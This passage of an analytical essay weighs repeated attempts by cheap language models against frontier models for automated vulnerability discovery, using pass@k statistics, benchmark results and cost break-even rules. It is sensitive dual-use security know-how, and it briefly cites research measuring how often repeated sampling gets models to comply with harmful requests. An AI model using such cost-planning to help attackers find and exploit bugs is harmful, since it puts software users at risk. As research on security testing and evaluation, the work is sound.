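
β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

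Each fraction is the chance that another attempt fails on a bug that all the earlier attempts missed. The fractions rise towards one because early attempts find the easy bugs. In the table, α is 0.5 and β is 24.5. The first attempt on a bug has a 2% chance of success. After 100 failures, the next attempt has a 0.4% chance, and after 1,000 it has about a 0.05% chance.

When k is large, the product shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), a power law. With α = 0.5, halving the number of missed bugs takes four times as many attempts. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 9,700 attempts per bug, compared with 149 if the bugs were equally hard to find.

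Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that this result does not depend on the Beta distribution. On any one problem, the chance that all attempts fail should shrink exponentially, as (1 − p)^k, but earlier experiments had found that success averaged over many problems improved much more slowly, following a power law. The paper's data came from language models solving 128 math problems and from attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests, and each individual problem or request showed the expected exponential pattern.

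The hardest problems explain the difference. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most problems with a success rate well above 1/k, so the remaining failures come mainly from problems with lower success rates. The number of these problems determines how quickly coverage improves. The researchers proved that failures shrink as a power law with exponent b if the number of problems with success rates near zero follows a matching power law, and that, under mild conditions, the reverse also holds.

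One model, Llama 3 8B, did not fit the pattern. It complied with every harmful request at least once within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard cases, and its failures fell faster than any power law. For someone who plans to make thousands of attempts at finding bugs, the number of nearly impossible bugs therefore matters more than the average success rate.

### Large Language Monkeys

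The power laws came partly from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which made repeated attempts a popular research subject. The paper gave models up to 10,000 attempts at math and programming problems. Its title refers to the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare.

In nearly every test, coverage kept rising up to the largest number of attempts tried. Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% with one attempt.

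The paper also compares a weak model with two stronger ones on price. All three worked on the same issues using the same harness.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | $0.0072 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | $0.13 | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.17 | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek solved more issues for less than a third of the money. This is good evidence that the exchange can work, but the price ratios were 18 to one and 24 to one, far above the starting ratio of four to one between Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The stronger models also had only one attempt each, so the table doesn't show which model would lead if someone spent $500 on each.

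The result also depended on the task. When Brown and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models the same amount of computation, the smaller one covered more problems on three math benchmarks, but the larger one almost always did better on competitive programming. The eight models in the Pythia family, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

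Within a model family, the curves had about the same shape when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, but they were shifted sideways. A weaker model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of a stronger model's attempts to reach any given coverage. If bug finding worked this way, a buyer could compare that multiple directly with the ratio of the models' prices. But the pattern held for models from the same family on the same task, and it may not hold between, say, a Chinese open-weight model and an American frontier model.

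Automatic checks were also essential for picking out correct answers. On a set of math problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when the researchers' methods had to choose one answer without such a check, their success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so they missed nearly all of the extra correct answers.

### Does training narrow what a model can find?

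Two models' curves can also cross as the number of attempts grows. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, while another solves eight of them 50% of the time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, the first model solves 5% of the problems on average and the second 40%. With 100 attempts per problem, the first solves more than 99% of them at least once on average, and the second 80%.

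Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this kind of crossing when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this common training method, a model tries many problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes its successful attempts more likely. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but in every benchmark the untrained versions overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of math problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

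Their explanation is that training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but also makes it stop trying some approaches that occasionally worked. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions, did better than its untrained version at every number of attempts.

If this applied to bug finding, a frontier model's advantage could be smaller over hundreds of attempts than on the first. But the experiments compared a model with its earlier version, not a weak model with a strong one, and other researchers soon questioned what the results meant.

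In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that untrained models often reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning, and that pass@k counts these lucky answers as successes. When they had another model check the reasoning and counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. This objection is weaker for programming, where Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. In this respect, a crash check is more like a programming test than a math answer.

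In a second reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the crossing but attribute it to the way researchers usually run the training. They point out that the model typically tries each problem eight times per round. If one attempt succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve that problem in 256 attempts anyway. More training on it can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike. In their experiment, the last three quarters of training raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's level on difficult benchmarks. So the loss of breadth seems avoidable.

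Tasks that involve tools are the closest comparison to bug finding. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts and the untrained one solved 77. The trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. But the two models differed on only six questions, which is too few to be confident in the lead. Only the trained model solved five of them, and only the untrained model solved the other.

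The dispute is still open. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues about standard training and attributes the decline to the loss of rare but correct approaches, while *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the question unresolved. A ranking based on single attempts may mislead someone choosing a model to run 100 times, so the test should use about as many attempts as the search will.

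### How to read a pass@k claim

The number of runs behind a claim is easy to check and often too small. For *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran several models eight times each on a known bug in the FreeBSD operating system. When the models had to read the whole file, GPT 5.4 identified the faulty function twice and the best open-source model, Qwen 3.6-plus, identified it once. One success in eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, so a 95% chance of at least one success might take anywhere from five attempts to 950. A model that fails all eight times could still have a success rate of 30%.

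Success over many attempts also depends on how each attempt is set up. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that the best setting for randomness depends on the number of attempts. One of their models did best at a low setting with one attempt and at a much higher setting with 100, because the higher setting made the attempts more varied. How much a model can do in each attempt matters too. In the search experiment, Zhai and colleagues note that if a question needs two searches and the second depends on the first, a model limited to one search per attempt can fail however many attempts it gets. Two pass@100 figures are therefore comparable only if the attempts had similar limits on time, tokens and tool use.

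The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Attempts that share notes or build on earlier results may do better or worse than the formula predicts. Several findings from one run also don't count as separate attempts. For example, *The History Is the Detector* (2026) found that when a model judged possible bugs in batches, each batch behaved partly like a single decision.

The riskiest claims extend a curve beyond the data. Researchers often do this by plotting the results on logarithmic scales and continuing the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, showed that this can fail badly, because the early part of a curve may follow a trend that fades as attempts increase. They instead used a Beta distribution to estimate how success rates vary across problems. When checked against 10,000 real attempts per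 problem, their forecasts were much more accurate than those from earlier methods. They also recommend using more of the test attempts on problems that no attempt has solved yet, since these determine the later part of the curve.

But even this method assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem. A Beta distribution always predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%, so it can't reveal a group of bugs that the model will never find. If a model has failed on a bug 100 times, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate on that bug is below about 3%.

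## Repeating one cheap model or mixing several

After a model has failed to find a bug 100 times, a tester has learned little except that the model rarely or never finds it. Another model may find it easily, and testers can afford to mix many of the available models. In 2026 studies that scanned the same code repeatedly, mixtures had a clear advantage on some sets of bugs and little or none on others.

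### Four passes over 95 known bugs

One of the most detailed tests comes from AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) collects 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's systems had found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each has a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The researchers tested whether ten small or inexpensive models, five of them open-weight, could find the same bugs in the unpatched code.

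The scanner follows a simple design from AISLE's *System Over Model*. For each CVE, it gives the model one to seven files, always including the faulty one, but no description of the bug. The model writes up to five reports, and several rounds of review discard the weak ones. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 terra, checks the reports against the official CVE description and accepts one only if it identifies the same code, cause, attack condition and effect. Each model made eight passes over all 95 CVEs, four with a generated briefing about the code and four without. The briefing made little difference.

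GPT-5.6 luna, a small closed model from OpenAI, found the most CVEs, 65 of the 95 in four passes. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best open-weight model, found 62, although its output tokens cost about one thirtieth as much. Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more CVEs in four passes than in one. When a model found a CVE, it missed the same CVE in at least one of its other passes 62% of the time.

| Search | Passes | CVEs found | Cost |
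|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna alone | 4 | 65 | $128 |
| Each of the four best models once | 4 | 68 on average | not reported |
| Three inexpensive models | 12 | 70 | $66 |
| All ten models, four passes each | 40 | 84 | not reported |

The mixture of three models found more than GPT-5.6 luna for about half the money, but it also made three times as many passes. Each luna pass cost $32, while the mixture's passes averaged $5.50. Twelve passes by a single cheap model would have shown how much of the gain came from mixing, but no model made that many. The second row is a cleaner comparison because both searches made four passes. Mixing added only three CVEs there.

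Simecek and colleagues also don't explain how they picked the three models. There are 120 ways to choose three models out of ten, and the best trio picked after seeing the results would look better than one chosen in advance.

The choice of bugs probably favors cheap models too. AISLE's own AI systems found all 95, so the set contains no bugs that only people or fuzzers have found. The models also had a median of 911 lines to read per CVE, whereas someone searching a whole project would run many passes on harmless files.

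#### A comparison that includes frontier models

HoF-Bench did not test any frontier model as a bug finder. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) partly fills this gap by running 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on a program that routes requests to language models. The program's vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models were less likely to be recalling published reports, although they may have seen its source code or related bugs in training.

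The open-weight GLM-5.3 found the most security bugs, averaging 121 per run, compared with 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 86.5 for GPT-5.5 and 76.5 for Claude Opus 5. But 15% of its security reports failed review or remained unresolved, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 48 runs found 265 distinct security bugs. Two runs of GLM-5.3 covered 160 of them, and 38 were each found by only one model. The true coverage is lower, because the 265 leave out an unknown number of bugs that all 48 runs missed. Most of the bugs found would not cause a crash. The largest groups were ways to bypass the program's content rules and ways to make it send requests to the wrong server.

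### Why repeats of one model are correlated

Some bugs are hard for every model. In HoF-Bench, the ten models found a given CVE 54% of the time on average, counting all four passes with the briefing. If that chance had been the same for every CVE and every model, fewer than one CVE would have been missed by all ten models, and fewer than one would have been found by all ten. Instead, 11 were missed by all ten and 21 were found by all ten. Adding a second model helps only to the extent that the two models find different bugs hard.

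To measure that part, Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each scanner a strength and each CVE a difficulty. The expected chance p that a pass succeeds follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + strength − difficulty,

where α is a constant. They then compared two versions. In the first, each pass is an independent coin flip with probability p. In the second, the scanner's actual chance on that CVE comes from a Beta distribution with average p, and all its passes share that chance. This version is called a Beta-binomial model. It has an additional parameter, κ, and the correlation between two passes by the same scanner on the same CVE is 1/(κ + 1).

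The Beta-binomial version predicted the results much better, by 155 points (standard error 21) on a standard score. Repeated passes therefore agree more often than strength and difficulty alone would predict.

Repeated failures on a bug probably occur because each model is unusually good at some bugs and unusually bad at others of the same general difficulty. One failure can't cause the next, because separate passes share no notes. If a model has failed on a bug several times, that bug may be one it is unusually bad at, so another pass is less promising than the average success rate suggests. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) reports the same pattern outside security, in a set of competition math problems and in a test of tool use.

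Suppose each model has, on average, a 30% chance per pass of finding bugs of a certain difficulty. With κ = 6.8, an estimate from another set of CVEs, the correlation between two passes by the same model is about 0.13. The table gives the chance of finding such a bug at least once.

| Total passes | All from one model | Split between two models | Split between four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 73% | 76% |
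| 12 | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Mixing models makes only a modest difference with four passes, much as in HoF-Bench. With twelve passes, a single model misses 9% of the bugs, while a mix of four models misses about 2%.

After k failures, the chance that the same model succeeds on its next pass is κp / (κ + k). In this example, it falls from 30% to 19% after four failures and to 12% after ten. At that point, a different model with a 15% chance would be the better choice, even though it is half as strong on average. This calculation assumes the tester knows how hard the bug is. In practice, ten failures also suggest the bug is hard for every model, so switching helps less than calculated.

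### Forty-one dollars or less than one

The estimate of κ comes from a study that found a much larger effect. Simecek, Cadek and Buran (2026), in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, ran 50 models ten times each on 50 public CVEs. They compared the cost of reaching at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the CVEs. The model that did best in a single pass would find about 27 on average, and repeating it until it reached the target cost $41. A mixture of cheap models reached it for less than $1.

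Part of this difference comes from price. The $41 pays for repeated attempts by the strongest model, and repeating one cheap model might also have cost far less. The 41-to-one ratio therefore combines the benefits of cheaper attempts and more varied ones.

The researchers also chose CVEs that models detected in some runs and missed in others. This is reasonable for a study of unreliable detection, but it favors any strategy based on many attempts because it leaves out bugs that no model ever finds. HoF-Bench did not filter its CVEs this way, and all ten models together found only 85 of its 95 (89%) in 80 passes, just short of the 90% goal in *Silent Failures*. On an ordinary program, this kind of mixture might not reach 90% no matter how much is spent.

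### Pillow: similar findings at a fifth of the price

*The History Is the Detector*, a study by IBM researchers, compares repeated runs of a small model with single runs of frontier models. The researchers' system turns the fixes for past vulnerabilities into rules, uses the rules to mark suspicious places in a program, and has a language model judge each place. In Pillow, a Python image library, it marked 8,115 places. The researchers had the small model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, judge them in ten separate runs and had several other models judge them once each.

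| Model | Runs | Findings per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1 | 125 | $71 |
| gpt-5-mini | 10 | 134 on average | $161 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 121 | $869 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 127 | $900 |

The ten runs of gpt-5-mini reported 243 different places in total. Only 56 appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one. The price of one GPT-5.5 run would cover five gpt-5-mini runs, which together reported about 208 places on average, compared with 127 from GPT-5.5.

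One run of gpt-5-mini reported 78% of the places that GPT-5.5 reported, and two runs of gpt-5-mini overlapped with each other about as much, at 79%. Switching to GPT-5.5 therefore added hardly more new findings than running gpt-5-mini again. After ten runs, gpt-5-mini had reported 97% to 99% of what each of the three models with similar totals had found. The narrow task may explain this, because models have less room to differ when the system has already picked a spot and stated what to check than when they choose where to look.

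A run also contains far fewer than 8,115 separate decisions, because the model judges the places in small batches and the verdicts in a batch tend to change together. The 509 places that received conflicting verdicts across the ten runs came from only 153 of the 1,345 batches.

#### Reports are not confirmed bugs

None of the Pillow findings went through a crash check, so the 243 places include an unknown number of false alarms. On 14 other programs, the IBM team tried to validate 2,125 findings from the same system. It rejected 1,099 as harmless or not exploitable and obtained evidence from a running program for 644. If Pillow is similar, many of the extra reports from repeated runs are false alarms. A model whose findings vary a lot from run to run will also cover more of another model's findings over ten runs, whether or not those findings are real.

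The Pillow snapshot contained 21 vulnerabilities that developers later disclosed and fixed. The rules and filters passed the code for only five of them to the language model, so no number of runs could have found the other 16. A typical run of gpt-5-mini reported one of the five, and the ten runs together reported four. Repetition helped, but five bugs are too few to measure the gain well.

### Bugs a model finds every time or never

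In some tests, repetition adds almost nothing. To study whether models find the same bugs when run again, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript programs. The answer key was the 44 findings in these programs from a conventional code scanner sold by their employer, Snyk.

Counting a finding once for each configuration that matched it, the models matched 158 of the scanner's findings in at least one run and 134 in all five. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting reported the same 25 findings every time, so the four runs after the first matched nothing new.

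A different model did help. Opus 4.6 never reported the scanner's findings on cross-site request forgery, a flaw that lets one website trigger actions on another in a logged-in user's name. Opus 4.7 and both configurations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported those findings in every run. Each Sonnet configuration matched 36 findings, 11 more than Opus 4.6 at its medium setting.

These results differ sharply from those on HoF-Bench, where most of the bugs that models found turned up in only some attempts. Much of the difference is probably due to the programs. Snyk's are tiny and contain many textbook flaws, while HoF-Bench uses mature projects. A model that recognizes a textbook flaw will usually do so every time, so repetition helps mainly with bugs that a model finds only sometimes. The scoring may also overstate how consistently models found the same flaws, because a report counted as a match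 if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong file.

The models' other reports were much less stable. Of 161 reports that matched nothing in the answer key, 80 appeared in only one of five runs and 22 in all five. Keeping only the reports that recur would not remove every false one. All 25 runs on one program reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database query. The report was wrong because the program only printed the query and had no database. All 25 runs on another program also reported an SQL injection, and this one was probably real, although Snyk's scanner had missed it. Because models can agree on a false report as well as a true one, neither repeating one model nor mixing several can replace an independent check.

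### Mixtures when only a crash counts

Someone who relies on crash checks needs a PoC as well as a correct description of the bug, but HoF-Bench required only the description. After four passes, each model had produced three to four distinct reports for every CVE it found. The benchmark's judge could pick the right one because it had the answers, but an attacker looking for new bugs would have to test them all.

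Of the 95 CVEs, 45 are in C and the rest are in PHP or JavaScript, where AddressSanitizer would not apply. The cheap models did worst on the C bugs. The median model found 14 of them, the best found 28, and all ten together found 36. For JavaScript, the best model found all 24. Combining models therefore adds more in C, where crash checks are most useful, at least for recognizing bugs.

Building the PoC may be a larger obstacle for open-weight models. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) required models to produce PoCs for bugs in large programs such as browser engines. Only nine of 2,179 failed PoCs from open-weight models crashed the target in the wrong place or in the wrong way, compared with 85 of 1,298 from closed models. Open-weight models also used their full 90 minutes on only 4.6% of tasks, compared with 23.3% for closed models. Mixing models that recognize different bugs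 will confirm few of them if none of the models can produce a crash.

Older results show that mixing can help under a crash check. *CyberGym* (2025) gave models a description of a known bug and asked them to trigger it, using a sanitizer to check for the crash. The best of eleven models succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks, and at least one model succeeded on 27.2%. *CyberGym* also ran one model, GPT-4.1, in four different agent programs. Their combined success rate was 18.4%, nearly double the best rate for any one program, so changing the agent program can add variety too. But each combined figure includes more attempts than the single result it is compared with, so some of the gain would have come from repetition alone.

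The researchers also had two models look for new bugs in 431 open-source projects. GPT-5 found 22 and the weaker GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found. Adding GPT-4.1 raised the total from 22 to 25.

DeepBinary, the Windows benchmark, provides newer evidence and replays every crash. The seven models it tested found 70 distinct bugs that still crashed a Windows version nine months newer, but only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Kim and colleagues counted 110 findings before merging duplicates between models. In 77 of them, another model had already examined the faulty function and never reported a bug there. The open-weight GLM-5.3 reported one bug after about 600,000 output tokens, in a function that all six other models had examined within their first 58,000.

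The small overlap between models is weaker evidence of different blind spots than it looks, because each model searched each component only once in that comparison. GPT-6 Sol, the strongest of the seven, also differed greatly from run to run, so two models with identical abilities would also show little overlap after one search each. Kim and colleagues compared eleven full runs of GPT-6 Sol with various analysis tools. The runs produced 324 findings that still crashed the newer version, which came down to 125 distinct bugs. The seven-model comparison had missed 76 of those bugs, and 58 of the 76 appeared in only one run.

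Judging by cost, repeating the strong model is better than adding most of the others. In the first experiment, GPT-6 Sol found 46 of the 70 bugs for about $4,300. The other six models together added 24 for about $21,700. Ten more runs of GPT-6 Sol cost $27,500 and added the 76 bugs that no model had found before. Some of that gain came from better analysis tools, which the other models did not get.

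DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, was an exception. It found 13 bugs that still crashed the newer version, at a total cost of $208. The ten extra GPT-6 Sol runs cost as much as about 130 such searches. But Kim and colleagues ran DeepSeek only once on each component, so nobody knows how many new bugs repeating the search would find.

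## The cost of one confirmed bug

In the Windows experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $16 per bug found, and GPT-6 Sol cost about $93. But DeepSeek found only 13 bugs while GPT-6 Sol found 46, and the first bugs found in any search are usually the easiest. It would be fairer to compare how much each model costs to reach the same goal, such as a 95% chance of finding a particular bug.

### The break-even rule

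To reach a chance T of at least one success, a model that succeeds with probability p per attempt needs k attempts, where (1 − p)^k = 1 − T. Taking logarithms gives

k = ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p).

The total cost is k times the cost of one attempt. Both models have the same goal, so ln(1 − T) cancels out of the comparison, and the weaker model is cheaper when

price ratio > ln(1 − p_strong) / ln(1 − p_weak).

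If the strong model succeeds on 40% of attempts and the weak one on 2%, the threshold is about 25. Apart from rounding to whole attempts, it is the same whether the buyer wants a 50% or a 99% chance of finding the bug.

The rule also works in reverse, giving the lowest success rate at which the weak model breaks even for a known price ratio.

| Strong model's success rate | Price ratio 4 | Price ratio 25 | Price ratio 100 |
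|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 12% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 44% | 9% | 2.3% |

At the starting ratio of four to one between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, if Fable found a bug 40% of the time, Kimi would have to find it 12% of the time. The bottom row is the hardest for a weak model because a strong model that nearly always succeeds needs only one or two attempts.

The rule assumes that the buyer pays for all k attempts, as happens when they run at the same time. A buyer who runs the attempts one at a time and stops at the first confirmed bug pays for 1/p attempts on average, which is 2.5 with the strong model and 50 with the weak one. The threshold is then the ratio of the success rates, which is 20 in this example.

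Both versions of the rule apply to one bug at a time, and using average success rates can give the wrong answer. Suppose a program has an easy bug, which the strong model finds 80% of the time and the weak one 20%, and a hard bug, which they find 20% and 0.2% of the time. The threshold price ratio is about seven for the easy bug and 111 for the hard one. Averaging the success rates gives a threshold of 6.5, so at a price ratio of 25 the weak model would appear cheaper for both bugs. It would actually be cheaper for the easy bug but more than four times as expensive for the hard one.

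### How the cost of checking changes the ratio

Each attempt also needs a check, which costs the same whichever model produced the PoC. Adding this cost to both prices brings their ratio closer to one. The next table again assumes that the strong model succeeds in 40% of attempts, at $5 each, and the weak model in 2%, at $0.10 each. A 95% chance of at least one success takes six attempts with the strong model and 149 with the weak one.

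| Cost of one check | Price ratio with the check | Strong model, total | Weak model, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 50 | $30.00 | $14.90 |
| $0.10 | 25.5 | $30.60 | $29.80 |
| $0.50 | 9.2 | $33.00 | $89.40 |
| $10 | 1.5 | $90.00 | $1,504.90 |

A check that costs ten cents removes almost all of the weak model's cost advantage, and one that costs 50 cents makes the weak model nearly three times as expensive as the strong one. The last row represents ten minutes of reading by an expert who earns $60 an hour. If a person had to judge every attempt, the weak model would be much more expensive than the strong one at these success rates, even if its tokens were free.

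An automatic check can cost far less than ten cents. In Fleischer and colleagues' Java experiments, testing whether an input reached a sensitive operation took at most six seconds in 90% of cases and at most 19 seconds in 99%. At the cloud computing price the researchers used, $0.051 per core-hour, 19 seconds on one core costs about 0.03 cents.

A more careful check, such as replaying a PoC on four virtual machines as DeepBinary does, would cost about 14 cents at the same rate if each machine had four cores and ran for ten minutes. That alone would be too much in this example. Testers can avoid most of this expense by running each PoC once and replaying only the ones that cause a crash. If one attempt in ten causes a crash, the replays add 1.4 cents to the average cost of an attempt.

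### Costs that token prices leave out

Before the first attempt, somebody has to build a test environment in which the program runs and the sanitizer works. Five security researchers spent a combined 15 weeks on the Java benchmark, which included building test programs, planting some of the flaws and writing a PoC for each one. A real search needs no planted flaws, but it still needs a working build of the target. This setup costs the same for both models, however many attempts they make, so the choice of model matters less to the total cost.

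Buyers can also run open-weight models on their own machines, paying for hardware instead of tokens. A server that costs $24 an hour and completes 60 attempts an hour costs $0.40 per attempt. If the server is busy only a quarter of the time, each attempt costs $1.60. Local models are therefore cheapest for people who can keep the hardware busy, while someone who wants a few hundred attempts will probably do better with a provider that charges by the token.

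Duplicates are a larger problem for the weak model. While it makes 149 attempts at a hard bug, it may repeatedly find an easier one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding the easier bug, the tester ends up with about 30 copies of it, and software or a person has to recognize that they are all the same bug. Six attempts with a strong model can produce at most six copies.

People still have to review the findings that pass the check, including any false ones. If 1% of failed attempts pass, 149 weak attempts produce about 1.5 false findings, while six strong attempts produce about 0.04. If an expert's time costs $100 per finding, reviewing the false ones adds $146 to the weak model's cost and $4 to the strong model's.

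Defenders have more work to do than attackers. A defender who wants the bugs fixed has to sort through all the findings, report them and help developers repair them, while an attacker can pick one promising crash and ignore the rest. Carlini and colleagues hired security contractors to check bug reports by hand before sending them to developers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. The team says it may eventually have to relax this human review because there are so many findings.

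Much of the work falls on people who did not choose to run a model. TechSpot (2026) reported that the number of publicly cataloged vulnerabilities fixed per Linux kernel release had risen to nearly 2,000 after years at around 500, and linked the rise to AI. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had helped find more than 1,000 critical bugs in Linux and other open-source projects.

### Most of the results for an eighth of the price

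The clearest evidence for the cheaper models comes from Gondar, a system that Fleischer and colleagues built for Java. Gondar first lists every place where a program performs a sensitive operation, and it found 8,262 in the 22 benchmark projects. Filters then remove places that an attacker's input can't reach or can't influence, which left 383 with GPT-5. One model-driven agent writes inputs that reach those places, and another tries to turn them into PoCs that trigger the sanitizer. The fuzzer Jazzer runs alongside both agents and makes small random changes to the inputs they produce.

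Fleischer and colleagues tested the system with seven models on the same 54 vulnerabilities. A sanitizer confirmed every success. The costs include cloud computing for the fuzzer. The last two rows show what Jazzer found on its own.

| Model | Vulnerabilities triggered | Total cost | Cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |
| GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 | $66 |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 35 | $392 | $11 |
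| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 29 | $148 | $5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |
| None, standard fuzzing | 8 | $98 | $12 |
| None, 50 cores for a day | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the third flagship model in the test, cost $2,919 and did about as well as the other two. GLM-5 found two to six fewer vulnerabilities than the flagships and cost between an eighth and a sixth as much. Spending the same amount on more fuzzing did not help, since Jazzer triggered as many vulnerabilities on the small budget as on the large one.

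The last few vulnerabilities cost much more to find than the average. Replacing GPT-OSS-120B with GLM-5 added six vulnerabilities for $244, or about $41 each. Replacing GLM-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro added another six for $2,659, or about $443 each. A bank that runs the software might pay $443 to learn of one more vulnerability, but someone who needs only one would have no reason to.

Fuzzing cost $97.92 with every model, which reduced the price ratio between them. In language model charges alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 59 times as expensive as GPT-OSS-120B, which cost about $50 for all 22 projects. With fuzzing included, the ratio falls to 21. An even cheaper model could have cut the GPT-OSS-120B bill by at most a third, because the other two thirds was for fuzzing.

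GLM-5 cost so little partly because its tokens were cheaper and partly because it stopped sooner. It never produced an input that reached the sensitive operation on 44 of the 88 routes through the code that the agents explored, and on 32 of those 44 it stopped after two inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 35 routes but stopped that early on only two of them. A setup that made GLM-5 continue might have found more bugs and cost more.

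Retries within a run helped GLM-5, the weaker model, more than Gemini. GLM-5 solved 32 of the routes with its first input and 44 in total, while Gemini went from 48 to 53. But these retries used feedback on how far the previous input had got, so we can't infer from them how much GLM-5 would gain from independent attempts.

A better test of the exchange would have spent as much on GLM-5 as on the Gemini run, which would have paid for almost eight GLM-5 runs. Other models triggered eight vulnerabilities that GLM-5 missed, but Fleischer and colleagues did not test whether repeated runs would find them.

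Gondar's result may not carry over to memory bugs in C. The flaws were mostly of familiar types, and Gondar gave the models information about where to look and what would trigger the alarm. That help mattered more than the model. GPT-5-nano triggered 27 vulnerabilities with Gondar, while Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered only 16 without it, even though the researchers gave it the exact location of each one.

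### Failed attempts belong on the bill

Searches for unknown bugs in large C programs cost much more per finding. According to Carlini and colleagues, the thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD found several dozen bugs besides the serious one, for less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 per run on average. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost less than $500. That limit is ten times the $50 that the team gives as an upper limit for the run that found the serious bug, mainly because it includes the cost of runs that found nothing.

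The same team spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg. These runs found several important vulnerabilities besides the 16-year-old flaw in the video decoder, and FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of them by the time of the report. Neither total appears to include the cost of the contractors who reviewed the findings.

Users of frontier models also run them many times, so a cheap model has to compete with the results of a thousand good attempts. In the OpenBSD campaign, Mythos Preview produced 40 findings per thousand runs at $20 per run, which gives a rough target of $500 per finding. A weaker model that cost $1 per attempt would match this if it produced at least one new finding per 500 attempts. The findings would have to be different bugs of similar importance, and nobody has reported an equivalent search of OpenBSD with a cheap model.

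The campaign can't provide a success rate for the break-even rule, either. Each run focused on a different file, so most of the thousand runs had no real chance of finding the most serious bug. Repeated runs on the right file might have found it every time, or the one successful run might have been lucky.

Vendors' price claims often have the same gap. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security-testing vendor Xint, describes tests of seven models on a critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best model in the first test ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. A later model found it for $43 in July, and by September the price had fallen to $4.24. But $4.24 is the price of a successful run. If only one run in ten works, the expected cost of finding the flaw is about $42.

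Even so, the first result is a reason to be cautious about running an older model repeatedly. The $350 spent would have paid for about 80 runs at the September price, but it produced no findings.

### When the stronger model costs less per bug

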